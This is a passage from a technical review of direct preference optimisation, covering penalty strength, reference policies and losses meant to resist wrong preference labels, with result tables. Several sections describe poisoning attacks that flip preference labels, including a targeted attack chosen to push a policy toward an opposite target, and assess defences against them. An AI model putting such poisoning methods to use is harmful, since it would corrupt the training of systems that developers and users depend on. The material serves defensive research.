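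Ranking tests would not have shown the decline in Mistral, because the DPO model that wrote the worst responses, the one with β = 0.005, was also the most accurate at ranking them. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose from 49.5% to 70.4%, and the accuracy of the implicit reward rose from 71.8% to 76.6%.

A few tokens changed far more than the rest. With a small β, the log-probability of some tokens fell by 10 on average, making them about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most, so the models wrote longer answers. Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty on whole responses does little to prevent such extreme changes to single tokens.

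### Win rate against drift

The same β can produce very different amounts of drift, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured both drift and win rate. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 TL;DR pairs, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC (hinge) losses. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

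Win rate rose and then fell as the models drifted further from the reference policy. With the weaker penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as drift increased.

The curve they fitted comes from RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on labels from a fixed "gold" reward model and measured how the gold score changed as a policy optimised the learned reward. With d for the square root of drift, the curve is

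R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, which is 7.4 times the drift at the peak. For DPO and the other two losses, this curve had half the error of a quadratic in drift. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, however, so the data don't settle the exact shape.

The smallest model drifted much further than the others at the same β and got worse almost immediately. Models trained with IPO generally drifted less than those trained with DPO, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline, which supports the theoretical case for a loss with a finite target. These differences also mean that a good β for one model or loss may be a bad one for another. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* reports an extreme example using an α-divergence in place of the KL divergence. With α = 0.7, the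 win rate rose from 41.2% at β = 0.1 to 58.5% at β = 0.000001.

Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation in DPO between the accuracy of the implicit reward and win rate, so a label-noise experiment that reports only preference accuracy gives little information about how well the policy writes. They also found that win rate rose at first as the chosen responses became less probable, and fell only when the drop in probability became large. Some of this drop, called likelihood displacement, may therefore be a normal part of successful DPO training.

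Training a small recurrent network with DPO on a single preference pair tended to move probability to sequences outside the data. This tendency appeared at all three values of β tested (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5), though the amount of probability moved varied between repeated runs.

These sweeps used models from 2024 or earlier, so the best values of β may differ for current models. The rise and fall in win rate is probably more general, since it also appeared with Gemma 2 2B on HH. Neither group added wrong labels.

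### Stronger and mismatched references

DPO can use a reference other than the model it starts from. Liu and colleagues also used two stronger models as references: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best score for each combination, with its β in brackets.

| Model trained | Its own starting model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
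|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family (Tulu 2 7B is based on Llama 2). With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 always scored lower than it had before DPO, and it broke down at every β of 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model in training, but four combinations are too few to establish what kind of resemblance matters. A shared tokeniser is not essential, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 have different ones.

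The best β was much larger with a suitable strong reference, probably because the penalty then has a different effect. With β = 10, the margin reaches 3 once the policy separates the two responses by 0.3 nats more than the reference does, so training mostly copies the reference's ranking of the pairs. Mistral 7B scored 18.74 in this setting and did not beat the reference's score of 20.55 at any β, so much of the gain may come from imitating the reference.

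A strong reference with a large β should also limit the harm from flipped labels. If the reference strongly favours the correct response, a flipped pair has little effect unless the policy favours that response even more strongly. Liu and colleagues trained only on the original labels, so they did not test this prediction.

Using the best DPO-trained Mistral as the reference for a new run from the original starting point gave a best score of 16.75, only half a point higher than before.

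### β as tolerance for poor responses

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* argues that DPO is already robust to poor-quality responses and that β sets the degree of tolerance. The argument uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within some distance η of the observed one. In the version for DPO, the policy maximises expected reward while staying within a KL divergence of η from the reference. Under this limit, β is the price per unit of drift that leads to the same policy. The paper gives the relation as

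β = √(V / (2η)),

where V is the variance of the reward over the reference's responses. The formula is exact if those rewards are normally distributed. With V = 1, a limit of 0.5 nats corresponds to β = 1, and a limit of 50 nats to β = 0.1. If the reference learned from poor responses, the policy must search further away to find good ones, which requires a smaller β.

The algebra is sound, but "worst case" is misleading. Ordinary robust optimisation uses the distribution with the highest loss, whereas this version uses the one with the highest reward, which is the best case. It therefore shows how far a policy can move from a bad reference, but does not guarantee good results when the data are bad.

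The β sweeps suggest that a weaker KL penalty (a lower β) works better when the reference policy is poor. On IMDB film reviews, a policy whose reference had been trained only on low-quality text did better with β = 0.01 than with 0.1. On HH, the experimenters replaced some chosen responses with rejected ones during supervised fine-tuning, and the best β fell as they replaced more. Both experiments kept the DPO preference pairs the same, so the results concern damage to the reference, not to the pairs.

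An appendix reports experiments that corrupt the text of HH itself by masking or replacing tokens. The table compares ordinary DPO's preference accuracy after these edits with its accuracy after label flips, all at β = 0.1.

| Change to the data | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Masking at 5%, 10%, 15% | 58.8%, 56.6%, 54.4% |
| Replacement at 5%, 10%, 15% | 57.8%, 54.4%, 52.4% |
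| Label flips at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 62.3%, 61.3%, 58.5%, 55.2% |

Masking at a ratio of 5% did about as much damage as flipping 30% of the labels. This experiment is closer to a direct test of response edits than the earlier ones, but its description does not specify whether the test pairs were also corrupted. If they were, part of the drop reflects a harder test. The edits were random corruptions rather than plausible rewordings, and the experiment did not vary β. The results give no evidence that DPO at its usual setting tolerates poor text within the pairs.

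### Changing β during training

The best penalty strength also depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1.4B on HH, where the two responses are often of similar quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. They then widened the gap in quality by keeping the chosen responses and replacing every rejected one with a response from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. With these pairs, a larger β tended to raise the win rate.

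Their method adjusts β for each batch:

β = β₀ · [1 + α · (M − M₀)].

Here β₀ is the usual value, M is the batch's average margin, M₀ is a running average of earlier margins, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Batches with large margins get a stronger penalty. The method also trains on only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with margins close to M₀.

The same formula can set β for each pair from that pair's margin. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 1, a pair with a margin of 3 gets β = 0.2, and one with a margin of −1 gets β = 0. Since the gradient is proportional to β, the second pair has no effect on training. Setting β this way could remove flipped labels, but it would also remove correct pairs that are hard for the model. At margins below −1, β becomes negative and training reverses the label, so a practical version needs a lower limit on β.

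Setting β per pair made the policy worse. When 40% of the data came from the wide-gap set, the win rate on HH was 29.2% with a fixed β, 34.9% with β set per batch and 16.8% with β set per pair. Wu and colleagues explain that per-pair values magnify the effect of outliers.

Part of the full method's gain comes from its data filter. For Pythia-2.8B, adjusting β raised the win rate from 51.5% to 55.2%, filtering alone raised it to 53.4%, and doing both raised it to 57.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the length-controlled score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.4% to 43.4%.

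These comparisons measure average quality without deliberately flipping any labels. Wu and colleagues found that dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients helped, and they suggest that such pairs are prone to flipped labels. But hard pairs with correct labels also have large gradients, so the improvement doesn't show that the dropped labels were wrong.

### Moving the reference

Other methods change the reference policy instead of β. Fu and Xue describe TR-DPO as updating the reference during training, either by blending in the current policy or by replacing the reference with it at intervals. sDPO splits the dataset into parts and uses the policy trained on one part as the reference for the next. Both methods can carry errors forward, as repeated rounds of DPO do.

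Fu and Xue try to limit this accumulation by averaging the parameters of the policies from all earlier rounds. They learn the weights of the average from preference data, with a bonus for spreading the weights evenly. They use the merged model as the reference for the next round. They tested the method with flipped labels at β = 0.1, and the table gives win rates after three rounds.

| Labels flipped | Previous policy as reference | Merged reference |
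|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The merged reference did better at every flip rate, but it did not consistently reduce the harm from flips. Flipping 10% of the labels caused a loss of 2.4 points with merging and 4.2 without it, but flipping 30% caused a loss of 11.9 points with merging and 10.7 without it. Merging therefore seems to have improved training in general more than it protected against wrong labels. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because Fu and Xue chose the bonus strength that gave the best win rate in their evaluation.

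With 10% of labels flipped, sDPO, which uses each round's policy as the next reference, scored 61.8%. Using an equal average of the starting model and all later policies as the reference raised the score to 63.7%. Part of this gain may come from a stronger effective penalty. If every round learns the same reward, three rounds of sDPO at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at about 0.033. With the averaged reference, three rounds move the parameters of a log-linear policy only 1 + ½ + ⅓, or about 1.83, times as far as one round, which is equivalent to one round at a β of about 0.055. Fu and Xue kept β fixed, so the effect of averaging can't be separated from that of a larger β in their experiment.

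### Removing the reference

A loss can also leave out the reference policy, which makes the margin β · (log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)). Liu and colleagues prove that this corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The penalty then pulls the policy towards giving every response the same probability instead of towards a trained model.

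On Mistral 7B, the best version of this loss scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long as DPO's. ORPO, which replaces the reference with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, scored 14.7 under similar conditions. That beats DPO at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01, so a comparison that left β untuned at 0.1 would have wrongly favoured ORPO.

SimPO outperforms DPO without a reference policy by dividing each response's log-probability by its length. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues measured scores of 44.4% for SimPO and 40.4% for DPO. Average quality therefore doesn't show whether a loss needs a reference.

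Keeping a reference policy might make training more robust to flipped labels. The simple reference-free loss worked best with β = 100, where a difference of only 0.1 nats between the two responses gives a margin of 10. A flipped pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore starts with a weight of almost 1, instead of one half as in DPO, and keeps that weight until the model has nearly reversed its ranking. Neither comparison added flipped labels, so this disadvantage is predicted from the formula.

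### β and the flip rate together

A few studies vary both β and the number of wrong labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* tests random flips, measuring reward on IMDB and preference accuracy on HH. With 40% of the IMDB labels flipped, lowering β did not restore the reward that DPO reached on clean labels. In experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, raising β did not protect against random errors either. The evidence covers too few settings to show how the best β changes with the flip rate.

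The IMDB experiments also show that low drift is not evidence of clean data. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, the policy moved away from the reference more slowly than with clean labels, because the contradictory labels partly cancelled out and the policy learned less.

An invented example shows why one β may not suit every preference. Suppose that 99% of readers prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference policy gives A a log-probability 10 nats lower than B's. With unlimited data and an ideal policy, A becomes the likelier answer only if β is below 0.46 with clean labels, 0.21 with 10% of labels flipped at random, or 0.13 with 20% flipped.

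On a second question, the reference policy already favours the correct answer by 2 nats, but an attacker has flipped enough labels that only 40% favour that answer. The correct answer remains more likely only if β is above 0.20. When the labels for the first question are clean, β = 0.3 gives the right answer to both questions. When 10% of the first question's labels are flipped at random, only values of β between about 0.20 and 0.21 give both right answers, and at 20% no value does. A large β protects the second answer by limiting what the policy learns from the attacker's labels, but it limits learning from the correct labels on the first question just as much.

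## Changed losses that reduce the effect of wrong labels

Raising β weakens correct and wrong labels together. Several methods leave β alone and instead change how strongly each label acts on the policy.

### Mixing in the flipped label

Conservative DPO treats every label as possibly flipped. Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed it in 2023. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss −log σ(m). The loss for a pair, as Chowdhury and colleagues set it out, is then

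(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m),

where ε is the flip rate that the user assumes. The second term is the loss the pair would have if its labels were exchanged. Since ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the whole expression simplifies to ℓ(m) + εm, which is the DPO loss plus a constant charge for each unit of margin.

The slope in m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest at

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

With label smoothing, where ε is the assumed probability that a label is wrong, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is log((1 − ε)/ε). This target is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 0.41 for ε = 0.4. If the margin exceeds the target, training pushes it back down. A pair with a single label therefore has a finite target, as it does under IPO. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the target difference between the two log-ratios is 22. Flipping the label only moves the target margin from 2.2 to −2.2.

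However, conservative DPO doesn't recover the preference strength lost to the flips. In the earlier example, random flips of 10% reduce a 99% preference for A to 89.2%, or log-odds of 2.11. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 in effect applies the flips a second time. Its best margin corresponds to an 81.4% preference for A, or log-odds of 1.47, which is further from the clean preference than plain DPO gets on the same labels.

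### Subtracting the flipped label

Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, reverses the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

((1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

The loss is designed to equal the clean DPO loss on average over random label flips. Let m be the margin with the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the label is intact, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m). With probability ε it is flipped, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m). In the average, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and ℓ(m) is multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves exactly ℓ(m). This assumes that ε is the true flip rate and that flips are independent of everything else about the pair.

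With many votes, the best margin satisfies σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the observed share of votes for A. This inverts the formula for random flips. With ε = 0.1, an observed share of 89.2% gives back the original 99%.

The trouble comes with few votes. The loss simplifies to

ℓ(m) − (ε/(1 − 2ε)) · m,

so a larger margin now earns a constant bonus. If the observed share is 1 − ε or more, no finite margin is best. Suppose ten people label the pair above and 10% of labels flip. At least nine of the ten labels will favour A about 70% of the time, which is already too many for a finite optimum at ε = 0.1. With one label per pair it happens every time.

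Neither DPO nor robust DPO has a finite optimum for a single label. DPO's loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient weight approaches zero as the margin grows. The robust loss falls without limit because its gradient weight never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. In the earlier calculation for one pair at β = 1, DPO took about 240 million steps to reach a log-ratio difference of 20, while robust DPO with ε = 0.1 takes about 72. The correction therefore removes the slowing effect that a large β had provided.

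Chowdhury and colleagues also derive a loss from the ordinary likelihood of the noisy labels, −log((1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)). They set it aside because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. Despite this bias, with many votes it has the same best margin as robust DPO. It also never falls below −log(1 − ε), so it would avoid giving an unbounded bonus for large margins.

### What robust DPO guarantees

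The guarantee covers log-linear policies with d features, trained on n pairs of responses written by the supervised fine-tuned policy. With high probability, the distance between the learned parameters and the optimal ones is at most a constant times

(1 / (γ · β · (1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n).

Here γ is the smallest slope of σ at any margin the policy class allows, and the formula assumes that the pairs differ in every feature direction. The gap in expected reward is at most this distance times a factor that grows when the features vary much more under other policies than under the fine-tuned policy.

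To keep the same accuracy, n must therefore grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same rate as in Im and Li's analysis of plain DPO. The same bound holds for clean DPO with ε = 0, so it also limits the difference between the clean and noisy results to the sum of their two errors.

The theorem assumes that all parameters lie within a ball of fixed radius, which keeps the loss bounded. For neural networks, the bound has an extra term that doesn't vanish as the amount of data grows.

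Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier scored them. The team kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained for 1,000 steps.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
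| Robust DPO | 0.99 |

In RLHF, applying the same correction to the reward model raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94, while the conservative version reached 0.87. These conditions suit robust DPO well, because the flips were random and the close pairs, on which honest annotators would disagree, had been removed. On HH with Llama-2-7B and an assumed ε of 0.1, the improvement in win rate over the starting policy was 51.2% for robust DPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

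### Estimating the flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Noisy held-out labels can be used for this. If a share ε of them is flipped at random, a policy with a true preference accuracy of a will score ε + (1 − 2ε)a, so the better policy still scores higher on average, but by less. At a flip rate of 40%, a true difference of five points shrinks to one, which takes a large validation set to detect. Preference accuracy also depends only on the signs of the margins, so it may not show that a high ε has made them far too large.

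A more direct way to estimate the rate of wrong labels is to give annotators some pairs with known answers. If they get 10% of 400 such pairs wrong, the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. But these test pairs tend to be easy, and people probably make more mistakes on close ones. An attacker who recognises the test pairs can also label them correctly.

Comparing the labels with a trusted ranking of the responses is less reliable than it looks, because honest annotators also disagree with the ranking. If they would contradict it in a share v of cases, and the actual labels contradict it in a share D, then

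ε = (D − v)/(1 − 2v).

Suppose D is 35%. If honest disagreement is about 29%, as estimated earlier for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the flip rate ε is 14%. If it is 25%, ε is 20%. In either case, using the raw 35% as ε would greatly overestimate the flip rate.

The next table shows how a wrong estimate affects the preference for A that each method learns with unlimited data. In this example, 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, so 74% of the observed labels favour A.

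| Assumed ε | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 69% |
| 0.20 (correct) | 90% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 62% |
| 0.30 | 100% (no finite margin) | 60% |

For robust DPO, underestimating the rate of wrong labels is much safer than overestimating it. An estimate of 0.10 still corrects part of the error, while 0.30 makes the margin grow without limit. Conservative DPO keeps the margin finite, but every increase in ε moves the result further from the true preference, even when the estimate is correct.

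### Giving less weight to labels the model disputes

Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO), the method proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, needs no flip rate. It replaces the average loss with

−β′ · log(average of exp(−ℓ(m)/β′)),

where β′ is a new setting, separate from β, with a default of 1. Each pair's usual weight in the gradient is multiplied by exp(−ℓ(m)/β′) and divided by the average of that quantity, so pairs with a high loss count for less. The paper illustrates this with two pairs whose losses are 0.1 and 1.0. At β′ = 0.1 the multipliers are about 2 and 0, so the second pair has practically no influence. At β′ = 1 they are 1.42 and 0.58. As β′ grows, the method turns back into DPO.

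The next table compares a pair's weight in the gradient at three margins. The Dr. DPO weights leave out the division by the average, which is the same for every pair.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Noisy-label likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
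| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The first three losses give the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Dr. DPO gives those pairs no more weight than pairs the model has already learned, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model does not clearly rank either way.

At β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ(m)) equals σ(m), so the method maximises S, the average of σ(m) over the data. Random flips change this average to ε + (1 − 2ε)S, which is highest for the same policy that maximises S. With unlimited data, random flips therefore don't change the best policy, and the method doesn't require knowing ε.

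The drawback is that, at the default setting of β′ = 1, the best margin does not depend on how strong a preference is. If 55% of votes favour A, the average of σ(m) is highest when the margin for A is infinite, as it is at 99%. No value of β therefore keeps the ideal policy near the reference, even when the votes are split. For β′ above 1, the best margin is β′/(β′ − 1) times the log-odds of the votes, so β′ = 2 doubles the log-odds. Actual training stops long before the margin becomes infinite. With 40% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* measured a drift of 7.96 for Dr. DPO and 8.32 for DPO.

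The paper derives the loss from worst-case optimisation, but Yang and colleagues point out that the result is a soft minimum of the losses. A worst-case method would put more weight on the pairs with the highest loss.

### When a high loss means a wrong label

These losses all assume that a label is probably wrong if it contradicts the model's preference. How often that is true depends on the flip rate. Suppose a model's preference probabilities are exactly right, and it gives a label a margin of −3. At a flip rate of 10%, the chance that the label was flipped is 69%. At a flip rate of 1%, it is only 17%, and the other 83% of such labels correctly record a minority preference. Reducing the weight of these labels on fairly clean data therefore mostly discards genuine disagreement.

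A real model has only an imperfect estimate of the true preferences, and it ranks the responses in many correctly labelled pairs the wrong way round because it hasn't learned those preferences yet. Training on these pairs would often improve the model most. If the fine-tuned model gives a fluent but wrong answer to a medical question, the pair that corrects it may have a high loss for much of training. Dr. DPO would give that pair less and less weight as the model became more confident in the wrong answer.

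*ROPO* also filters the preference pairs. It gives each pair a weight and fixes the total weight in advance, so it keeps the pairs that the current policy fits best. Its loss suppresses the gradients of doubtful pairs. The timing of the filtering matters because the loss separates clean labels from noisy ones only once the policy is close to its optimum.

### Results on Anthropic HH

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* compares these methods by training Pythia-2.8B on HH with randomly flipped preference labels. Win rates come from GPT-4, which compared each policy's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. All figures are percentages.

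| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flipped | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 58.69 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| Robust DPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every flip rate, but most of its lead over DPO is already present on the original data. It is 2.6 points ahead there and 3.6 points ahead with 40% of labels flipped. From 0% to 40%, accuracy falls by 8.4 points for DPO, 7.4 for Dr. DPO and 7.3 for robust DPO. The paper attributes the lead on the original data to errors already in HH, which is plausible, though a loss that moves the policy faster could produce the same lead. IPO reached 61.45% at a flip rate of 30%, ahead of robust DPO.

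The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rises by five points and robust DPO's by 1.4 when 40% of the labels are reversed. Worse labels shouldn't improve the answers, so the measurements probably vary by several points from run to run, and the table gives no error bars. On Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, robust DPO 60.5%, DPO 59.1% and conservative DPO 53.5%.

The people who ran this comparison also designed the winning method, and the same is true of the IMDb experiment with robust DPO. Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own loss and have less reason to tune the others. In both papers, conservative DPO brings little or no benefit, as expected from its formula, but neither group had a reason to make it look good.

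### Allowing for the worst preferences

DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose, requires more than one bit of information per pair. It takes an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the first response, which might come from repeated votes, a judge model's scores or a reward model. An imagined adversary can then replace q by any probability p that satisfies

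(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

where ρ sets how much the adversary may change. Training uses whichever p makes the current policy's loss highest. Because the loss is linear in p, the answer is always to move q by the full √(ρ · q(1 − q)) against the policy's current preference, stopping at 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues can therefore calculate the worst case exactly, at almost no extra cost.

The difference between ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) is m, so short of those limits the method adds

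√(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |m|

to the DPO loss. This is a penalty on confidence that is strongest for even splits and disappears for unanimous preferences. Unlike a squared penalty, it can hold a margin at exactly zero. With ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero whenever q lies between about 35% and 65%, and the policy then keeps the reference's ranking of the two responses.

DPO-PRO would prevent the earlier attack on a near-tie, in which moving ten votes in a hundred cut DPO's probability of A from 0.88 to 0.12. It would keep that probability at the reference's 0.5 before and after the votes moved, but the model would also not learn the real slight preference for A.

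The protection depends on q accurately reflecting the uncertainty in the label. With one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes and the method is ordinary DPO. Ten votes from a judge model with a consistent bias will agree with each other, so the penalty will again be close to zero. For users who want some robustness with single votes, Kim and colleagues suggest setting q to 1 − ε or ε instead of 1 or 0. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this gives the same optimal margin for the labelled response as conservative DPO with an assumed flip rate of about 0.195.

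They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, used a reward model to supply q, and added noise by mixing each q with its opposite. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by the reward model and by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model, no noise | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini, no noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
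| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

At 30% noise, DPO and Dr. DPO both score higher than DPO-PRO on the reward model's measure in Kim and colleagues' table, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads on that measure at every noise level. Both also rank higher when GPT-4o-mini is the judge. DPO-PRO leads on both measures only at 60%. With that much noise the majority preference is reversed, so all the methods are learning to prefer the worse response, and the one that learns least does best. This is useful if someone has poisoned most of the data, but it doesn't show that DPO-PRO can extract a correct preference from noisy labels.

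A second experiment used Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to write reward functions for choosing which mothers in an Indian health programme should receive phone calls. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% noise, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. The result with noise is DPO-PRO's best in the paper, but its win rate nearly doubled when the labels got worse, which suggests that chance or some feature of the test played a large part.

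### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Unlike these methods, the Trim-K method of Yang and colleagues was designed for an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. For a log-linear policy, flipping a pair shifts its gradient by β · Δ. The defender can calculate the length of this shift before training, and it is the same whether or not the attacker has flipped the pair. Trim-K ranks all pairs by this length and drops the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but reduces their weights.

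Trim-K has a bound on the gradient error that holds for any K flips, and the stability argument turns it into a bound on the policy shift. The gradient bound must allow for both the clean pairs that trimming discards and the flips among the pairs that remain, so its closed form is never smaller than the corresponding bound for DPO with no defence. Yang and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't rank methods, so the case for trimming has to come from experiments.

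Their main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts. A small sentence-embedding model turned each prompt and response into 384 fixed features, and training adjusted only the 384 weights on them, with β = 1. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs with the largest β‖Δ‖, and in a targeted attack. The targeted attack picked pairs one at a time, choosing the flip whose direction best matched the remaining push needed to reach a target policy. The target was as far from the reference as the clean policy, but in the opposite direction.

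The table gives the candidate-set KL from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels. Lower is better. The quadratic penalty has λ = 0.001, and the defender knows the true number of flips.

| Method | No flips | Random | Largest-impact pairs | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
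| Trim-K with quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K achieves its best result, a fall from 0.155 to 0.018, against an attack that flips exactly the pairs Trim-K removes. Trim-K therefore removes every flipped pair, and the remaining 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 pairs. Training on clean labels with the same pairs removed gives the same figure.

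The targeted attack selects pairs for their direction as well as their size, and only 42% of its flips fell among the pairs that Trim-K drops. Trimming therefore removed 20,232 flipped pairs along with 27,768 clean ones. The share of wrong labels in the remaining data fell only from 30% to 25%, and the policy ended up further from the clean policy than with no defence. Most of the improvement came from the quadratic penalty, which reduced the KL from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced it by another 9.3%, to 0.118. Removing the same number of pairs at random would have achieved about a quarter of that further reduction.

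Robust DPO's performance depends heavily on the kind of error. It was by far the best method against random flips in a test run by a rival group, but it was the worst against the targeted attack, even though it had been given the correct flip rate. Under the robust loss, a flip shifts the gradient by β · Δ/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 times as much as under DPO when ε = 0.3, while the curvature that resists the shift stays the same. The shifts from random flips mostly cancel, so enlarging them does little harm, but the shifts from chosen flips add up. Conservative DPO multiplies the shift by 1 − 2ε instead, so on this reasoning it should resist an attacker better than DPO does, but Yang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

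Dr. DPO failed in a similar way. Once the attacked labels dominate some direction, the model learns them, and the clean pairs that contradict them then have a high loss. Dr. DPO gives those clean pairs less weight. It also did worse than DPO on random flips here, contrary to its paper's results on HH. The two results use different measures, and a policy can rank responses well while still being far from the one that clean DPO would learn.

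WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for preferences that vary between groups or over time, had the lowest KL under the targeted attack, lower than Trim-K with its penalty. Their KL was about 0.1 in every column, including the one with no flipped labels. In this setting, WDPO adds a term that grows with the squared distance from the reference parameters, so it resembles the quadratic penalty. KLDPO gives high-loss pairs more weight, the opposite of Dr. DPO.

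### The cost of defending clean data

A defence can move the policy even when there is no attack. On clean labels, the quadratic penalty alone moved it by 0.069, which is more than flipping 30% of labels at random moved undefended DPO. Trim-K has no effect if K is set to zero, but if K is set for 48,000 flips and none occur, it moves the policy by 0.018, or by 0.007 with the softer version.

Yang and colleagues describe the 30% attack as a severe stress test. They also ran smaller targeted attacks on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets and measured the KL over only the two responses in each held-out pair.

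| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
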